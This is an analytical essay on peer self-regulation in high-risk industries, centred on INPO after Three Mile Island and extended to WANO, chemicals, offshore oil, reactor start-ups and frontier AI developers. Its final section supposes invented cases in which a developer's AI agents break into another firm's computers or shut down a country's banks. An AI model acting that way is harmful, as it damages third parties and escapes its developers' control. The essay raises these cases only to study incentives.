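The argument is that few people know which utilities run their reactors well, so an accident at one plant makes the public lose trust in all of them, and politicians and regulators respond with rules that apply to every plant. This makes the industry's reputation what economists call a public good, because every company benefits from it, including those that do nothing to protect it. As Trout explains, this allows free-riding, because a company can spend less on safety than its peers and still benefit from their good records.

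The careful companies then have a reason to interfere with the careless ones. They can't do this well individually, so they create a body that sets standards, finds out who falls short and puts pressure on them. Rees calls this "communitarian regulation". It combines "industrial morality", a shared idea of how a responsible operator behaves, with the "communal pressure" that holds companies to it. Eventually the companies build responsibility into their own routines, for example by studying near misses at other plants, and need less outside pressure.

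Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry Self-Regulation*, extend the argument to other industries. They think economists have largely ignored self-regulation because they study individuals more than groups, and that most theorists of regulation have dismissed it too early. But they claim only that it can work in some contexts, with an important role for the state and other outsiders. Trout cites them for the view that self-regulation will decay unless the industry faces a permanent threat of stricter regulation.

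Companies would want a body like INPO out of self-interest, and would listen to it partly for moral reasons. A sceptic might accept the self-interest but doubt the moral reasons, which raises the question of how much self-interest can explain on its own.

### A worked example

Suppose that 40 companies run similar plants, and that an accident at any one of them would cost the industry $100 billion. The company at fault would lose $5 billion, and the other 39 would split the remaining $95 billion in losses equally. These figures are invented to illustrate the incentives.

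One of the companies could spend $20 million a year on better training and maintenance, which would cut its yearly risk of an accident by 1 in 1,000. On average, this would save the industry $100 million a year. But the company would save only $5 million of that, so it would be $15 million a year better off not spending the money.

The other 39 would save $95 million between them, or about $2.4 million each, so they want the company to spend the money. But someone has to inspect its plant, document the faults and argue with its chief executive, which costs $4 million a year. No company will pay $4 million to save $2.4 million, and each would prefer that another did it. If all 40 split the cost of a joint body, each pays only $0.1 million.

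| Decision | Yearly cost to whoever decides | Yearly saving to whoever decides |
|---|---|---|
| The company takes more care | $20 million | $5 million |
| One peer confronts it alone | $4 million | $2.4 million |
| All 40 pay a joint body to confront it | $0.1 million each | $2.4 million for each of the 39 peers |

A shared fate gives each company a motive to police the others, but not enough reason to behave well itself. Companies that want to inspect a peer are no more virtuous than it is, and if they face the same costs, they are skimping at their own plants too.

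The companies would all gain from an arrangement that bound every one of them. Each would spend $20 million on its own plant and $4 million on its share of confronting all 40. In return, its expected losses would fall by $100 million a year, $95 million of that from improvements at other companies' plants. An executive might therefore vote for strict inspections and still be annoyed by an inspection of the company's own plant.

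The joint body also has to be able to make the company improve. If it only asked, the company would still be $15 million a year better off skimping, so the body needs to threaten it with consequences at least that bad. The peers could instead pay the company to improve, at less than $0.4 million each. Lending it experienced staff is a mild version of this. But if they were too generous, other companies might let their own plants decline and wait for help.

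A regulator can make up the difference more easily. The shutdown of Peach Bottom cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million. If skimping brought a 6 per cent chance each year of a shutdown that expensive, the expected cost would be $15 million a year.

Embarrassment, by contrast, affects the chief executive personally. He doesn't pay the $20 million himself, but he does have to explain a poor rating in front of his peers. The calculation explains why the utilities paid for INPO. Their executives often obeyed it probably in part because of the morality Rees describes, or at least because they cared what their peers thought of them.

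### Did the accident hurt the other utilities?

The example assumes that most of the damage falls on companies that did nothing wrong. The engineering history article *Panic at Three Mile Island*, on ETHW, calls public confidence in nuclear power "by far, the greatest casualty" of the accident, and says that stricter oversight greatly increased operating costs and led many utilities to cancel planned plants. *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (Bowen, Castanias and Daley, 1983) adds that the NRC took longer to license completed new plants. The delay would have been expensive for a utility that had spent years building one.

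But the industry was already in trouble before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, point out that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article written soon after the accident mainly blamed rising prices for oil and other fuels. People used less electricity than the utilities had expected, so the utilities slowed construction, and nuclear plants were cut first because they tended to be the most recent orders. An accident can still hurt a declining industry, but one can't attribute every reactor cancellation after 1979 to Three Mile Island.

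Share prices should help to separate the accident from the longer decline, because investors react to news within days. Economists look for abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. For utilities with their own reactors, β was about 0.35 before the accident. If α is close to zero and the market falls by 2 per cent in a week, such a utility's share price should fall by about 0.7 per cent. If it falls by 3 per cent, the abnormal return is about −2.3 per cent.

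Bowen and his co-authors applied this method to daily returns. Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) summarise the results in *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy Stocks*. Utility shares had significant negative abnormal returns after the accident, and companies with large nuclear commitments lost more than companies without them. Hill and Schneeweis, also writing in 1983, used monthly returns and found significant losses at nuclear utilities, but not at others, in the month of the accident and the month after. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, found that bond investors also demanded a higher return for the risk of lending to any electric utility, especially one with reactors.

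Chen, Linke and Zumwalt (1983) disagree in *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*. They compared 17 utilities that ran their own reactors with 28 that had no nuclear plants, over the 60 weeks before and after the accident. The running totals of weekly abnormal returns for both groups fluctuated around zero. Only General Public Utilities (GPU), which owned Three Mile Island, had a persistent decline. Its total reached −121.6 per cent after a year, which is possible because it is a sum of weekly percentages. They concluded that the accident had a negligible effect on other utilities. In *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, a later version of the work, they challenged Bowen and his colleagues' method.

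Alternatively, they allowed β to change after the accident and estimated each group's average abnormal return over the following 60 weeks. They found nothing significant, but this test could easily have missed a real loss, because a 6 per cent drop in the first week averages only 0.1 per cent a week over 60 weeks. Judging by how much the nuclear group's returns varied after the accident, the test would probably have missed a total loss of less than about 30 per cent. It showed no significant loss even at GPU, which had cut its dividend and told its shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy without government help.

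Chen and colleagues did find that returns became almost twice as variable at the nuclear utilities. But the same thing happened at the utilities without reactors, so something other than nuclear power must also have been making investors nervous. The accident probably reduced the value of the other nuclear utilities, but it's hard to say by how much. Share prices may also understate the damage, since a utility with regulated prices could hope to charge its customers for new safety equipment.

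The companies didn't all have the same amount to lose. According to *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents*, companies with reactors near cities lost more than others. So did companies with more nuclear capacity that were already in trouble with the NRC, a result that Ferstl and colleagues attribute to the period after Chernobyl. These differences are a problem for the shared-fate argument because they suggest that investors didn't consider every company equally bad. If well-run companies lose less from another company's accident, they have less reason to police the badly run ones, even though they are the best qualified to do it.

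Later accidents suggest that the damage often spreads through government policy. Two studies that Ferstl and colleagues review found that American utility shares fell after Chernobyl, even though the reactor was Soviet and on another continent. After Fukushima in 2011, Ferstl and colleagues found significant effects on nuclear utilities in Japan, France and Germany, but only weak evidence of one in the United States. They think investors in the first three countries expected policy to change. Germany had announced within three days that it would reconsider nuclear power, and Japan went on to shut nearly all its reactors for several years. Japan's shutdown is the clearest example of a shared fate, since most of those reactors had not had an accident.

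### What the other owners did about the lawsuit

In March 1980 GPU sued Babcock & Wilcox, which had made the reactor, and blamed the company for the accident. TMI-Alert's *Legal History of Three Mile Island* puts the claim at $500 million, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) puts it at $4 billion. They settled in January 1983, when Babcock & Wilcox agreed to give GPU up to $37 million in rebates on equipment and services over ten years.

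Trout, citing an opinion article in *The Washington Post*, says that other plant owners had pressed for a settlement. The case was revealing damaging information about how GPU ran its plant and how Babcock & Wilcox controlled the quality of its work. The NRC reviewed the trial record because it thought the evidence might change its understanding of the accident, according to its *Report of the Review of the Babcock and Wilcox General Public Utilities Lawsuit* (1983).

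If the newspaper was right, this is good evidence that the owners thought they shared a reputation. But they used their influence to stop bad publicity, which isn't the same as making plants safer. Other operators might have learned something from a longer trial. Companies that fear each other's scandals have a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about near misses. INPO's secrecy could serve either purpose, so outsiders have some reason to be suspicious of it even if INPO's motives are good.

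### Why didn't the utilities create INPO in 1975?

The utilities also shared a legal liability. The Price-Anderson Act governs how the public is compensated after a nuclear accident. Each operator buys private insurance to cover claims up to a limit. In 1975 Congress added a requirement that every operator in the country contribute when claims from an accident exceed that limit. In effect, the operators insure each other, an arrangement Devanney calls a "suicide pact".

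Trout objects that a shared financial risk isn't enough. If it were, the utilities should have started inspecting each other's plants soon after 1975. They didn't, and when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, the lesson didn't reach the other operators. Operators pay into the second layer only after an accident, as Trout notes, and a chief executive can easily ignore a bill that might never come. The utilities created INPO and began paying premiums in advance to their own mutual insurer, the future NEIL, only after Three Mile Island.

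Executives also have to believe that an accident could happen. Suppose the companies in the worked example thought that better training would cut the risk by only 1 in 100,000. Each peer would then expect to save about $24,000 a year, and even the joint body, at $100,000 each, would look like a waste of money. The Kemeny Commission found a similar complacency before Three Mile Island. The accident didn't change the pooling rule, but it made it much harder to believe that nobody would ever have to pay.

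This makes the argument less encouraging for an industry that hasn't yet had a disaster. Its companies may have strong reasons to police each other but not be persuaded to do it until they have the kind of accident that policing is meant to prevent.

### What else has to be true?

Trout, again drawing on Gunningham and Rees, says peer pressure, fragile public trust and the threat of regulation made self-regulation possible. The American nuclear industry had several other advantages, and it's not obvious which of them INPO needed.

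In 1979 the utilities barely competed for customers. Most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices, so Duke Power lost nothing by helping another utility run its reactors better. Helping a competitor is harder, especially if its failure would bring you its customers. When states began to open their electricity markets in the late 1990s, ZNetwork's *Deregulation of the U.S. electricity*, an article in an activist magazine, warned that utilities were running their ageing plants as hard as possible while investing very little in them. But Hausman found that safety improved at the plants that utilities sold, and INPO survived. INPO was already nearly 20 years old when competition arrived, though, so its survival doesn't show that fierce competitors could have founded it.

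There were also few enough companies to fit in one room. In the worked example, a peer gains by confronting the company alone if there are 24 companies or fewer, because its share of the saving is then more than $4 million. INPO has 22 members today. They are very unequal in size, and one with a fifth of the industry would have enough at stake to act alone even in a much larger group. With hundreds of members, more of them could hope to do nothing without being noticed. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, warns that free-riding can lead companies to leave such a body until it collapses. We can't tell from INPO's history whether its size prevented this, because it has always been small and leaving it would put an operator's insurance at risk.

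Devanney argues that the big nuclear utilities effectively control INPO and aren't inclined to welcome new competition. He favours independent inspectors who would compete for work and answer to the insurers, as he says happens in shipping. That would make it harder for established companies to use safety standards against newcomers. But inspectors who compete for customers may be too lenient with them, unless the insurers are strict about whose work they accept.

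American plants use similar technology, which matters more for INPO's ability to police them than for its members' motives. An engineer who knows one pressurised-water reactor can usefully inspect another, and a warning about a valve at one plant may prevent an accident at another. American share prices fell after Chernobyl, which suggests that the public and investors worry about all reactors even when the designs differ. Companies could therefore share a reputation without being able to judge each other's work. However, engineers with similar equipment may also share a mistaken belief about it, as the boric acid at Davis-Besse showed.

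The companies also need to know who the laggards are. Before INPO, a chief executive might have heard rumours about a badly run plant, but he couldn't compare it with 40 others on the same scale. INPO's ratings made this possible, but peer pressure can do little about a bad plant that everybody thinks is good. INPO identified Peach Bottom early but apparently missed Davis-Besse.

Rees emphasises a common professional culture, which the veterans of Rickover's navy gave INPO. The evidence that this made companies obey INPO is mostly anecdotal. In a comment on Devanney's blog, somebody who had experienced both INPO and NRC inspections wrote that his plant would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when it thought it was right. He disliked INPO's visits at least as much as the NRC's. Peach Bottom's executives, however, fought INPO as well. Not all of the industry had this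 culture in 1979, when many of the chief executives had spent their careers on coal. INPO spent years teaching it to them, so another industry might be able to build such a culture too, if its companies were patient enough.

The evidence is strongest for the government backstop. The NRC could threaten the whole industry with more rules and act against a single company that wouldn't cooperate, as it did at Peach Bottom. But a regulator's power to close a plant doesn't always frighten the people who run it, and the NRC's 1992 warning to Millstone's trustees had little effect.

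## Has the model worked outside the established US nuclear fleet?

Nuclear operators around the world, chemical manufacturers and offshore oil companies each set up a safety body after a disaster, and each body was weaker than INPO. The start-ups now building small reactors in the US could join INPO, but most haven't.

### Nuclear operators worldwide

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl hurt the nuclear industry's reputation far beyond the Soviet Union. In May 1989 about 140 delegates from 29 countries met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now has around 130 members with about 460 reactors.

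WANO copied INPO's peer evaluations but had less power over its members. Wahlström and colleagues wrote in 2003 that WANO reviewed a plant only at the plant's request, always kept the results confidential, and treated the station manager as its customer, whereas INPO reports to the chief executive. WANO made reviews an obligation of membership in 2006, and by 2010 it had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once. But its members answered to more than 30 governments, so no single regulator backed it, and it had no equivalent of NEIL.

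On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. WANO had reviewed the plant twice, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013). A Japanese industry body had also reviewed it twice, and WANO had once examined TEPCO's head office.

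WANO's reports on TEPCO are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether WANO's teams ever asked about tsunamis. TEPCO says only that its outside reviewers mainly found things to improve in operations, maintenance and radiation control. The plant's fatal weakness was that, in the older units, TEPCO had put backup power equipment close together, where one flood could disable all of it. TEPCO separated this equipment in Unit 6 and at its newer plants, but many of its nuclear staff thought rebuilding the older units would cost far too much. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) argues that TEPCO could and should have upgraded the plant, for example by moving generators and batteries to higher ground or into watertight bunkers.

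TEPCO had a small-scale warning in 1991, when a corroded pipe leaked seawater into Unit 1's turbine building and disabled an emergency diesel generator. The company repaired the fault but missed the more general lesson that water could disable the backup power, just as the general lesson of the 1977 Davis-Besse incident had been missed.

Better findings might not have helped much. TEPCO admits its nuclear division was always undergoing some review or audit, and employees tried to avoid findings instead of learning from them. When they did get one, they tended to deal with it neatly and move on. TEPCO wrote this after critics had called its previous report self-justifying, so it had a reason to be hard on itself. But Wahlström and colleagues had already noticed that many people at the plants saw peer reviews as an extra burden.

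Japan also had a government regulator as a backstop. In 2002 TEPCO disclosed that it had covered up problems in its inspection records, after General Electric reported two of the cases. The regulator closed one reactor for a year, and by April 2003 TEPCO had shut down all of its reactors for checks. The company responded by writing thick manuals. Government inspectors spent much of their time checking its documents, so TEPCO had good reason to fear the regulator, but mainly over paperwork.

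INPO studied the Fukushima Daiichi accident at TEPCO's request and concluded that neither TEPCO nor "the broader commercial nuclear industry" had been prepared to keep reactors safe in such extreme conditions (INPO, 2012). That is also a criticism of peer review, since the reviewers came from the same industry.

WANO set up a commission in April 2011 to decide what to change after Fukushima. Its recommendations included a wider scope for WANO and a more credible peer review process, according to a presentation by WANO executive Felgate, *Post Fukushima WANO*. The changes deal directly with the gap at Fukushima. WANO's reviewers now look at how plants store used fuel, and the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reports that WANO has also extended its work on design safety. WANO's *Peer review* describes a move towards a review every four years, with a follow-up after two.

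WANO says that it and its members completed 12 safety projects after the accident, but that count measures effort more than safety. Reviewers also still depend on plants to be honest. In February 2012, less than a year after Fukushima, the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost power during maintenance, and the water leaving the reactor warmed from 37°C to 58°C. The station manager hid this from the regulator and his head office. Felgate used the case in his presentation.

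INPO has helped make up for some of WANO's weaknesses. Place told Gallier that INPO employees run some of WANO's programmes in London. They also help its Paris centre, which took on many plants when utilities left the Moscow centre because of the war in Ukraine. INPO does this largely to protect its own members from the effects of a foreign accident. This is good evidence that its members still feel like hostages of each other and will pay to reduce a risk they can't control.

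### The chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies worried that the public would lose trust in the whole industry. In 1988 their trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Members had to accept its principles and follow codes of practice on subjects such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. But in the early years members reported on their own progress, and the association had no real system for punishing those that fell behind.

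King and Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of chemical releases from American plants, to follow members and non-members from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

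This adjustment matters because the whole industry was getting cleaner. Suppose a plant releases 120 tonnes in a year when a typical plant of its kind releases 100. A few years later it releases 110, but the typical plant is down to 80. The plant can truthfully announce a reduction, although it has gone from 20 per cent above the typical level to almost 40 per cent above. (The numbers are invented.)

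King and Lenox found that members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. Members may have differed from other companies in ways the study couldn't measure, such as having already made the cheapest reductions. The study measured routine pollution, and a programme could prevent explosions without reducing that. But Responsible Care had a code on preventing pollution, so the study was a fair test of whether members kept one of their promises.

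In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King studied reputation in the chemical industry by measuring how companies' share prices reacted when another company had an accident. Other companies' shares tended to fall too, especially those of companies in a similar business, so the companies were mutual hostages. After the industry adopted Responsible Care, accidents did less damage to other companies' share prices.

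Together, these findings suggest that the programme protected the industry's reputation without making its members any cleaner than their competitors, which weakens the case for self-regulation. Investors' confidence may have been reasonable if they expected fewer accidents or thought the programme would prevent new regulation. But if a company can protect itself from the effects of other companies' accidents by joining a programme that looks responsible, it has less reason to make those companies improve. Shared risk can then lead to good public relations instead of the strict policing it is supposed to encourage.

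### Offshore oil

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started the worst offshore oil spill in American history. BP operated the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had prepared the cement that was supposed to seal the well. The government then suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf for several months, including by companies that were not involved in the accident.

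The presidential Oil Spill Commission made its case for self-policing in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its January 2011 report. It concluded that offshore companies would not reduce the risk of accidents enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone would not be enough either. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists three similarities the commission saw with nuclear power: each industry's reputation depended on its worst performers, companies needed the government's permission to operate, and the government could never match their technical knowledge.

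BP's history supported the case for peer pressure. The company said its injuries and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. Over the same period, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and a spill of more than 200,000 gallons of oil from its Alaskan pipelines went unnoticed for up to five days. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls and sprains, but had neglected the risk of a major accident.

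It's less certain that peers would have caught the problem on the rig. BP's drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. A month before the explosion, reviewers working for Transocean surveyed the Deepwater Horizon's crew and found the rig "relatively strong in many of the core aspects of safety management". But 46 per cent of those surveyed thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. INPO would probably consider that a serious finding, if its evaluators could get the crew to tell them about it.

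The commission also saw differences that would make INPO hard to copy. The nuclear industry had only 26 utilities, whereas the offshore industry was more fragmented and its work more varied. Oil companies also compete with one another and want to keep some drilling methods secret. An editorial in the Oil & Gas Journal acknowledged that competition, secrecy and antitrust law were obstacles, but said the proposal deserved serious attention.

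The INPO model is harder to apply to offshore drilling because oil companies depend on contractors for critical work, while INPO can hold the company with the operating licence responsible for its plant. In August 2009 a well blew out in the Timor Sea, off Australia, after its cement seal failed. Halliburton had done the cementing there too. The official inquiry decided not to criticise Halliburton, because the well's operator had been in control of the work. An offshore version of INPO would have to evaluate contractors as well as oil companies, or it could miss problems that a contractor repeats from one well to the next.

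The commission didn't want the new body to be run by the American Petroleum Institute (API), which both writes technical standards for the industry and lobbies for it. The commission complained that API's standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", according to *API is compromised says Deepwater report*, from the campaign group Oil Change International. The NRC's Peter Bradford had warned INPO's founders about the same problem in 1980. The government had also relied on API's work when it wrote its own rules, so weak industry standards had made those rules weaker too. The commission's staff wanted independent audits, with rewards and sanctions, according to the Insurance Journal (2010).

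API set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 anyway. 24/7 Wall St. objected in an article titled *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry* (2011). The Center organises independent audits of companies' safety management systems, collects data on incidents and shares the lessons. It is an improvement on having no such body, and federal rules now require offshore operators to have these systems audited. But the Center is still part of API, and it has no equivalent of INPO's ratings or the insurance that depends on them.

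The Center for Offshore Safety's effect on safety is hard to measure. It publishes figures on its members' performance, but companies that choose to join a safety group may be more careful to begin with. Big oil spills, like meltdowns, are too rare to show whether the Center has made them less likely.

### New reactor companies

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, aiming to have them running by 4 July 2026. That August the department chose ten companies for its Reactor Pilot Program, which lets them test reactors with the department's authorisation instead of an NRC licence. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies then taking part, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

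Camacho asked all the companies about their plans. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy made no commitment but said that joining INPO's programmes was possible. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics didn't reply.

Aalo gave the most detailed explanation. An adviser to the company said it was hard to adapt INPO's model to smaller reactors, and that Aalo wanted to know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors before committing. Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. This is a reasonable position for a company that doesn't yet sell electricity. Scott Morris, the former NRC official, said businesses question any expense that doesn't directly increase their profits, and newcomers haven't seen how INPO can make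 a plant more reliable.

INPO replies that a serious accident at any nuclear plant, including a newcomer's, would cause trouble for the whole industry. Place said that 11 suppliers had joined the programme and that INPO had signed nondisclosure agreements with seven other companies so that they could talk without giving away their designs. INPO has also invited newcomers onto a committee that advises it on what they need. Place argues that INPO's experience is relevant to unfamiliar reactors because people make mistakes at every plant and much of the equipment outside the reactor is similar. INPO staff already visit a gas-cooled reactor in China several times a year.

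But INPO was hesitant about the pilot programme too. In January 2026 Place told Gallier that INPO had not decided what support, if any, to give reactors that the Department of Energy authorised.

The companies did not wait to start their reactors. Antares's Mark-0 reached criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, on 4 June. Valar's reactor in Utah followed on 18 June, a reactor from Deployable Energy, a newer participant, on 30 June, and Aalo's reactor 19 minutes into 4 July. Oklo's Groves-1, in Texas, started on 5 August. By 22 November, seven new American microreactor designs had reached criticality during the year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). The other two were a Los Alamos experiment and a small version of a Westinghouse reactor, both tested at a government site in Nevada.

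Antares, Valar, Aalo and Oklo were therefore all running reactors within four months of Camacho's article, and none of them had been in INPO's supplier programme when the article came out. The immediate danger was small. Patel (2026), in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*, quotes the director of the Idaho National Laboratory as saying that Mark-0 had produced essentially no measurable energy. Decay heat melted the fuel at Three Mile Island, and a reactor run like Mark-0 builds up very little of it.

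Longer runs at higher power will be riskier. Antares has taken Mark-0 apart and plans to run its successor at full electrical power for six months in 2027. In October the Department of Energy approved Radiant's safety analysis, the first in the programme to cover full-power operation. In November, according to Oklo (2026), the department cleared Groves-1 for unrestricted operations, but Groves-1 is a research and training reactor that won't supply electricity.

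The tests may also make it easier to get a commercial licence, because a rule the NRC finalised on 22 October lets applicants use data from Department of Energy and military demonstrations (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). Companies could therefore reach the commercial market with habits they formed outside INPO.

### Which conditions were missing?

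| Industry | Who checks the companies? | What can the industry body do to a laggard? | What supports it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear utilities | INPO's teams, which include peers | Give it a poor rating, go to its board or suspend it | The NRC and NEIL |
| Nuclear operators worldwide, before 2011 | WANO's teams of peers, with little attention to design | Little beyond confidential criticism | National regulators of varying strength |
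| Chemical companies, in the 1990s | Mostly the companies themselves | Very little | Ordinary environmental regulation, with no link to the programme |
| Offshore oil companies, since 2011 | Independent auditors | Little beyond withholding its approval | Federal rules that require audits |
| Reactor start-ups, in 2026 | The Department of Energy | Nothing, unless they join INPO | Possibly the NRC and insurers, once they sell power |

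Companies in the weaker cases also shared a reputation. Chemical companies lost value after each other's accidents, and the government stopped careful oil companies from drilling as well as BP. Companies in both industries responded by creating safety initiatives but, as one would expect from their incentives, didn't give them power over their own members.

The clearest gap is that none of the three other industry bodies could threaten a laggard with a penalty as serious as losing its insurance. The chemical industry also lacked reliable inspections, so its association would have struggled to identify laggards even if it had wanted to punish them. The offshore industry has outside auditors, but its safety body belongs to its lobbying organisation.

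WANO is the hardest case to explain this way, because it had experienced inspectors and Japan had a regulator that could close reactors. Stronger sanctions would have done little to protect Fukushima if nobody had told TEPCO to move its generators. Fukushima lacked a review that covered the right subject, and so did Davis-Besse under INPO.

Most of these cases lacked several conditions at once, so the comparison can't show how much each one matters. The US utilities had also just had an accident in their own country, with their own type of reactor, which may have made them unusually willing to accept INPO.

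The start-ups haven't had such an accident, but they may eventually face similar pressure. Many of them will have to meet the NRC's training rule to get a commercial licence, and INPO's accreditation is an established way to do so. Before the start-ups sell any electricity, insurers could also make INPO membership a condition of cover, as NEIL in effect already does for the utilities.

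## Are frontier AI developers hostages of each other?

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a prospectus for its planned sale of shares. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, which could hurt Anthropic even if its own models weren't to blame. A utility could have told its shareholders much the same about reactors in 1979. But Anthropic also warned that pausing the training of its models could leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The utilities didn't face that risk, because a neighbouring utility couldn't take their customers while they retrained their crews.

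Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The main American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. They are hostages of each other only if a serious accident at one would leave the others worse off, even after counting any customers they gained from it.

### The case for a shared fate

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, doesn't think developers share a reputation for everything they sell. People can use public benchmarks and reviews to find out how often a chatbot makes things up. Businesses have more trouble judging what a complex, fast-changing system will do in their operations, but insurers have begun to cover small and medium failures of this kind.

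Trout is more worried about rare catastrophes. No AI accident on that scale had happened when he wrote in December 2025, so he relies on comparisons with Three Mile Island and Fukushima. He argues that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, and that fierce competition gives each company a strong incentive to cut corners and leave its rivals with most of the damage. In the extreme case, the industry could collapse into an "AI winter", and consumers could lose the benefits of AI for a generation.

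His other concern is the unilateralist's curse, a philosophers' term for the risk that arises when several well-meaning people can each take a dangerous step without the others' consent. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one misjudges the danger and goes ahead. Suppose a new AI system is too dangerous to release, and each developer has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. With five developers, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10 per cent. With 20 developers, it is about 33 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, and the calculation treats the developers' mistakes as independent. Real developers use similar methods, so their mistakes would probably overlap.

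The curse gives developers a good reason to check each other's judgement, but fear for the industry's reputation won't make them do it, because a founder who is certain that his system is safe doesn't fear an accident.

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, uses Rees's phrase in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He writes that AI firms increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. Such a race gives companies a reason to copy a reckless competitor instead of restraining it. His other argument is closer to INPO's history. He thinks an AI incident that shut down a power grid or water system could tarnish the entire industry, and he points out that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent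 in 1979.

Bhardwaj also sees rival executives' new calls for mutual scrutiny as a sign of shared danger. Critics explain these calls differently. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture", because big companies can absorb the fixed costs of new rules and start-ups can't. An Axios article, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), reports his remarks. A Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial, reprinted by the Times Leader as *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*, makes the same accusation.

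In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), suspects nearly the opposite. She compares the AI companies' proposals with Meta's attempts to govern itself, which she thinks were mainly meant to keep the government away. Sacks fears too much regulation and Khan too little, so they can't both be entirely right. But a company with either motive would make much the same speeches about shared danger, so the speeches are weak evidence that developers are hostages.

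Anthropic's prospectus is slightly better evidence, since a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But companies list almost anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 pages.

### What a rival gains from an accident

The example of the 40 power companies left out something that matters a great deal in AI. When customers leave the company at fault, some of them go to its rivals. A rival's stake in preventing the accident is therefore:

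rival's stake = spillover loss − captured business

The spillover loss is what the rival loses when an accident makes people trust the whole industry less and governments regulate it more. Captured business is the profit the rival makes from the other company's former customers. The rival's stake is the spillover loss minus the captured business. If the stake is positive, the accident hurts the rival, which then has a reason to prevent it, but if the stake is negative, the rival gains from the accident.

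In 1979 captured business was close to zero because each utility had its own territory. A neighbour might temporarily sell some replacement electricity, but it couldn't keep the customers. Each of the 39 peers in the earlier example therefore had a stake equal to its full spillover loss, about $2.4 billion.

AI customers can leave much more easily. Anthropic's revenue comes largely from usage fees, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, so a customer can shift work to another company's model without closing its account. The market lead also changes quickly. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic, once seen as the underdog, had overtaken OpenAI in recent months. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published the next day, cautioned that the lead could be fleeting.

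The table gives two invented cases. In both, two developers each start with $500 billion in expected future profits, and one of them has an accident. In the limited accident, its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) break into another firm's computers. In the catastrophe, the agents shut down a country's banks and the developer goes out of business.

| | Limited accident | Catastrophe |
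|---|---|---|
| Profits lost by the developer at fault | $50 billion | $500 billion |
| Share of those profits that the rival captures | 50% | 10% |
| Captured business | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| Rival's spillover loss | $10 billion | $200 billion |
| Rival's stake | −$15 billion | $150 billion |

After the limited accident, customers blame the company and many move to its rival, which gains $15 billion. After the catastrophe, they blame the technology. Many stop using it, governments restrict what the rest can buy, and the rival loses $150 billion. If the rival expects a careless competitor to have more than ten limited accidents for every catastrophe, it can expect to profit from the carelessness. Its executives may not want accidents, but they have no financial reason to help prevent them.

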